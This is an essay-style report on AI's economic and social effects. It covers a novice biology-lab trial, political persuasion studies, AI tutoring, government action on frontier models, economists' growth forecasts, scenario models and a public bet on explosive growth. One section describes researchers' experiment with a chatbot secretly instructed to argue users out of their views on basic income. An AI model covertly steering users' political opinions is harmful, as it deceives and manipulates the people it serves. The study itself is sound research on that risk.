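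Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range is 0.7 to 2.6 times.

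Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show physical technique. People with AI also became less confident that it was useful over the weeks, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. These results are good evidence that a lack of practical skill limited beginners in 2025, and that high scores on written biology tests made AI seem more useful to them than it was.

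The result is less reassuring about the present, because models have improved greatly since then. A trained biologist would also be better than a novice at spotting bad advice. The trial did make some things easier than they would be for a real attacker by providing the laboratory and materials. Even a modest benefit could matter if the possible harm is enormous. Expected damage depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed and how much harm a success does, so making success 1.4 times as likely raises it by 40 per cent if nothing else changes.

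### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

AI could also change who wins elections without changing what the economy produces. Experiments give some reason to worry. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in surveys of 19,145 people, that leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. But researchers in such studies arrange the persuasive conversations, which might not happen otherwise.

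Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about the policy.

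The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed an effect that was probably real but tiny. The single open argument moved support by 21 percentage points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open argument. Participants whose habits gave it more than twice as many opportunities were no more persuaded.

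Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also lose more customers and be easier for outsiders to catch.

Few people have firm views on basic income, which made persuasion easier in the experiment. But the instructions were deliberately restrained and the participants knew they were in a study, so persuasion was harder in those respects. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions.

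A small effect can still decide a close vote. If a candidate leads by 50.4 to 49.6 per cent and every voter uses the chatbot, persuading one voter in 100 to switch changes the winner. If only a third of voters used it, the candidate would keep a narrow lead. The evidence therefore makes secret control of public opinion by this method look unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect on a nearly tied election.

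### Schooling

GDP would also be slow to reflect better schooling. National accounts usually value state schools by what they cost to run, so if pupils learned twice as much in a year for the same money, measured output would not change. The benefit would appear only when the pupils started work, perhaps ten years later.

Suppose an AI tutor raised its users' test scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. If only one pupil in five used the tutor, the average gain across the school would be 0.05 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in exam results. As in the persuasion experiment, the technology can do little for people who seldom encounter it. A tutor could also do harm if pupils let it do work they need to practise themselves, and GDP would be just as slow to reflect that harm.

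### Governments and the most capable models

Governments have begun to treat the leading models as consequential. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

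Three states have passed their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster explains the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| State | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
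| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such fines are small for these companies, so the law probably relies more on publicity. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, whereas the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after three months, though a report to New York officials would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

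Jones argues that governments have an economic reason to act because AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on everyone else. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety. This reasoning is sound if the risks are real, but it is not evidence that they are.

Official action is direct evidence of what officials believe, or of what they think voters believe. How much more we can learn from it depends partly on how large a burden the action imposes. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan is a small burden, so a legislator might vote for it while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Forcing an American company to withdraw its best products is a much larger one, which suggests that somebody in the government was seriously concerned. But they may have been wrong, and the return of the models after 19 days is equally consistent with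 a false alarm and with a problem that Anthropic had fixed.

Officials may also know things that the public does not, in which case their actions deserve more weight. Outside engineers could soon examine the flaws that led to the advice to take PHP systems offline, but the grounds for American decisions about AI models are much harder to check. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose how its testing arrangement worked. The June action therefore adds little to the evidence that the models themselves are dangerous, though it does show that general AI research now has political consequences.

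## Where forecasters disagree and what would settle it

People may disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they disagree about how the same capabilities would affect the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which matters more. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

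Participants said how likely each of three scenarios was to match AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

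An ability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability, which rules out the objection that AI might do the work but cost too much. However, participants were told that laws and habits might still delay the use of AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth in America, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

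| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 per cent is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2 per cent. The economists think rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger than they otherwise expect, with roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force. Output per hour would therefore grow by about 4 per cent a year, faster than total output. These changes are large, but no group's median forecast is close to 30 per cent growth.

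Economists mostly attributed their caution to slow adoption, an ageing population, political instability and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, also describes the 20% of participants who forecast the fastest growth. This group tended to expect AI to make scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would outweigh these obstacles.

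Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey, and just two respondents came from the group of well-known economists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

### Different AI or different economics

Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If so, forecasters who expect 2 per cent growth and those who expect 30 per cent would largely agree once they knew how capable AI would become.

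Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Some of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty and some from disagreement between economists. Each of these can in turn concern which scenario will happen or what growth will be within a scenario. For growth up to 2030, the shares are:

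| | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for only 16.4 per cent of the variance, and nearly all of it is about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI progress. Economists are much less sure of their own forecasts than one might expect from their arguments with each other.

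Most of these economists don't think the pace of AI matters very much for growth. The middle half of their estimates puts the chance of the rapid scenario between 6.7 and 20 per cent. If growth is 3.3 per cent under rapid progress and 2.0 per cent under slow progress, moving 13.3 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by only 0.17 percentage points. But the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a range of 1.6 percentage points.

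If everyone thought rapid progress meant 30 per cent growth, the same difference in probabilities would change expected growth by 3.7 points, and arguments about the pace of AI would matter far more. Cunningham's comparison included forecasts from people in the AI industry who expect such growth. He could therefore be right about the dispute between those people and economists, even if Karger and colleagues are right about disputes among economists.

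The scenarios are also broad. "Rapid" covers both AI that barely beats people at most tasks and AI that far surpasses them at everything. If two economists picture different systems, their disagreement will appear to be about economics when it is partly about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants' written answers described fairly similar AI.

Another survey provides some support for them. In February 2026, participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answer questions about AI every month, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's participants had. Their economic forecasts were still about the same. So greater confidence in AI's abilities doesn't seem to automatically raise growth forecasts, at least among the kinds of people who answer these surveys.

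### Why arguments have changed so few minds

According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median AI expert said 25 per cent. The institute's research director discusses the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

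The organisers then had participants read each other's arguments and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen from 5 to 2.5 per cent, while the AI experts' was still 25 per cent. The experts' median had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

The tournament forecasters may have failed to converge because they had too little time, since they had dozens of questions to cover. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either, but the follow-up was about whether AI endangers humanity, so it is weaker evidence about growth.

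In the Asterisk article, a writer who doubts that growth will explode attributes the disagreement to weak arguments, which should not move people far from beliefs formed over a lifetime. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

The superforecaster's probability of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and the AI expert's 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. An argument that doubled the odds would raise these probabilities to 9.5 and 40 per cent, so the two would still disagree. Evidence that multiplied the odds by 100 would raise the probabilities to 84 and 97 per cent, which would nearly end the dispute.

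The superforecasters' odds fell by half while the experts' did not change, so weak arguments can't be the whole explanation. If both groups had given the arguments the same weight, their odds would have changed by the same proportion. Their starting beliefs probably also affected which arguments they found convincing. Someone impressed by 150 years of steady growth may dismiss a model that predicts an explosion, while someone who has watched AI improve may not accept that record as a guide to future growth.

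### The assumptions behind three futures

More specific assumptions are easier to check. Korinek and colleagues built their three scenarios for the Anthropic Institute from a few quantities that people can measure, at least in principle.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
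| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP in 2030 compared with no AI** | **+1.6%** | **+8.3%** | **+32.4%** |
| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | **2.4%** | **5.4%** | **15.4%** |

The first three rows do most of the work. Multiplying them together, and then by labour's 60 per cent share of income, gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity. The productivity gains enter as natural logarithms, which are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80:

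- Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.7 per cent
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 3.2 per cent
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 14.4 per cent

As in Acemoglu's formula, the differences multiply, so the extreme gain is 20 times the modest one. Investment raises GDP further, and in the extreme scenario the country has 56 per cent more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI. If firms found it much harder to add capital than in the model, GDP would be 21 per cent higher instead of 32 per cent.

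People who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree about growth. Someone could accept the extreme scenario's assumptions about what AI can do and how much it helps, but expect people to use it only as often as in the modest scenario. They would then predict a productivity gain of about 5 per cent, a third of the extreme figure.

The forecasts in the survey of economists are five-year averages, so they aren't directly comparable with growth in the single year to 2030. Averaged over 2025 to 2029, the three scenarios imply growth of about 2.3, 3.7 and 8 per cent a year. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 per cent is slightly above the modest scenario, and their forecast for rapid AI progress, 3.3 per cent, is below the substantial one.

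The public's forecasts depend on the question. When Karger and colleagues asked people directly about growth, the median forecast was 2.4 per cent. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. With those answers as inputs, the model produced a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or the model leaves out obstacles they have in mind. The answers also varied very widely, and about 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

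Leam (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, objects that the scenarios, like most economic studies of AI, are about supply, and that few of them address what the extra productivity would be for. The objection is reasonable for the extreme scenario, in which people would have to buy a third more output within a few years. Moll and Imas make sufficient demand one of their five conditions for double-digit growth. The objection matters much less for the modest scenario, where the extra output equals about ten months of ordinary growth.

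### A much faster forecast of capabilities

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects AI to improve much faster than Karger's economists did. Everyone who worked on its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds of this before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

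Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such estimates are hard for outsiders to check, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. But the forecast can be tested soon. If no such AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the group's central prediction will have been wrong.

If it is right, the economists' 14 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030 was far too low. But their growth forecasts could still be right, because most of them expect growth of only 3 or 4 per cent even if progress is rapid. The arrival of superhuman AI researchers would test Cunningham's explanation directly. If he is right, economists should then raise their growth forecasts sharply.

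### A bet on growth of 15 per cent

In August 2026, five people bet on part of the dispute and agreed to settle it using official statistics. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win the bet if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a year at any time up to the last quarter of 2033. The terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

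At odds of 4 to 1, someone who cares only about expected winnings should bet on fast growth if they think its probability is above 20 per cent. The threshold may be higher for MacAskill's side, because money is worth less to people in a world where everyone is much richer. If each dollar were worth half as much to them in that world, they would need a probability of about 33 per cent to break even. Their decision to accept the bet therefore suggests that they think fast growth is quite likely, or that they wanted to make a public point.

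A win for MacAskill's side would be very strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy, since no ordinary boom has come close to 15 per cent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, that win would probably come around the start of 2030. But it would not show that most people were better off, because in the same scenario total pay in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

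A win for Moll and Ho would settle much less. They would win even if GDP per person grew by 14 per cent every year from 2027 to 2033, which would make it two and a half times as large. They would also win if growth stayed at 2 per cent, rose to 5 per cent or exploded in 2034. The bet is a good test of whether growth will explode soon, but not of whether AGI is merely a scientific achievement, an ordinary technology or a source of large gains that arrive late.

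### Earlier signs

Shenk argues that the assumptions behind the rival forecasts already lead to predictions we can test. The share of work done with AI should be among the first figures on which the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios diverge. All three start in mid-2026 with AI involved in about 1.4 per cent of work, which is the 14 per cent of tasks it affects multiplied by a 10 per cent rate of use. The model's growth curves imply that by mid-2027 this share will be about 1.9 per cent in the modest scenario, 2.8 per cent in the substantial one and 4.5 per cent in the extreme one.

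Current surveys of firms' AI use differ by much more than that, so repeating the same survey would be more useful than comparing different ones. A difference would take longer to appear in GDP, because almost all of the gap between the scenarios opens up after 2027.

The economists in the Karger survey also made forecasts that could help show whether AI progress is slow or rapid. They expect generative AI to assist with 8 per cent of work hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24 per cent if it is rapid. They expect AI to use 2.3 per cent of America's electricity in the slow case and 7.4 per cent in the rapid one, and labour productivity to grow by 2.0 and 3.2 per cent a year respectively. The differences in work hours and electricity are easier to detect, but they measure how much people use AI rather than how much it helps. Productivity measures the benefit but is noisier.

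Relative wages could show whether weak links are holding the economy back, because pay should rise for whatever work is still scarce. By 2030, wages outside office and professional jobs rise relative to wages within them by about 50 per cent in the extreme scenario, 6 per cent in the substantial one and less than 1 per cent in the modest one. Relative wages may be a clearer signal than the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, which could have several causes.

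These signs, along with the evidence on cost and adoption, bear on the four positions in different ways:

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific question | Test scores keep rising, but finished work still costs more from AI than from people | Firms expand their use of agents after trials and spend less on checking |
| An ordinary technology | Use rises steadily, while hospitals and banks take years to reorganise | Heavily regulated industries reorganise within a year or two |
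| A transformation | AI is involved in 4 or 5 per cent of work by mid-2027, and cheap robots start doing varied physical jobs | AI use levels off, or robots still need people for most physical work in the 2030s |
| Large gains that come late | Automated work gets much cheaper, while pay rises for the work AI can't do | Growth passes 10 per cent while most physical work still needs people |

Some results would favour more than one position. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect steady adoption with productivity growth of 2 or 3 per cent, but Jones and Tonetti's main forecast would look much the same for decades. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find out why the gains were small. Slow adoption would be the better explanation if firms took years to use AI that could already do a task well and cheaply. If they had adopted it quickly but output was still limited by the work of electricians,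 nurses or code reviewers, the better explanation would be weak links.
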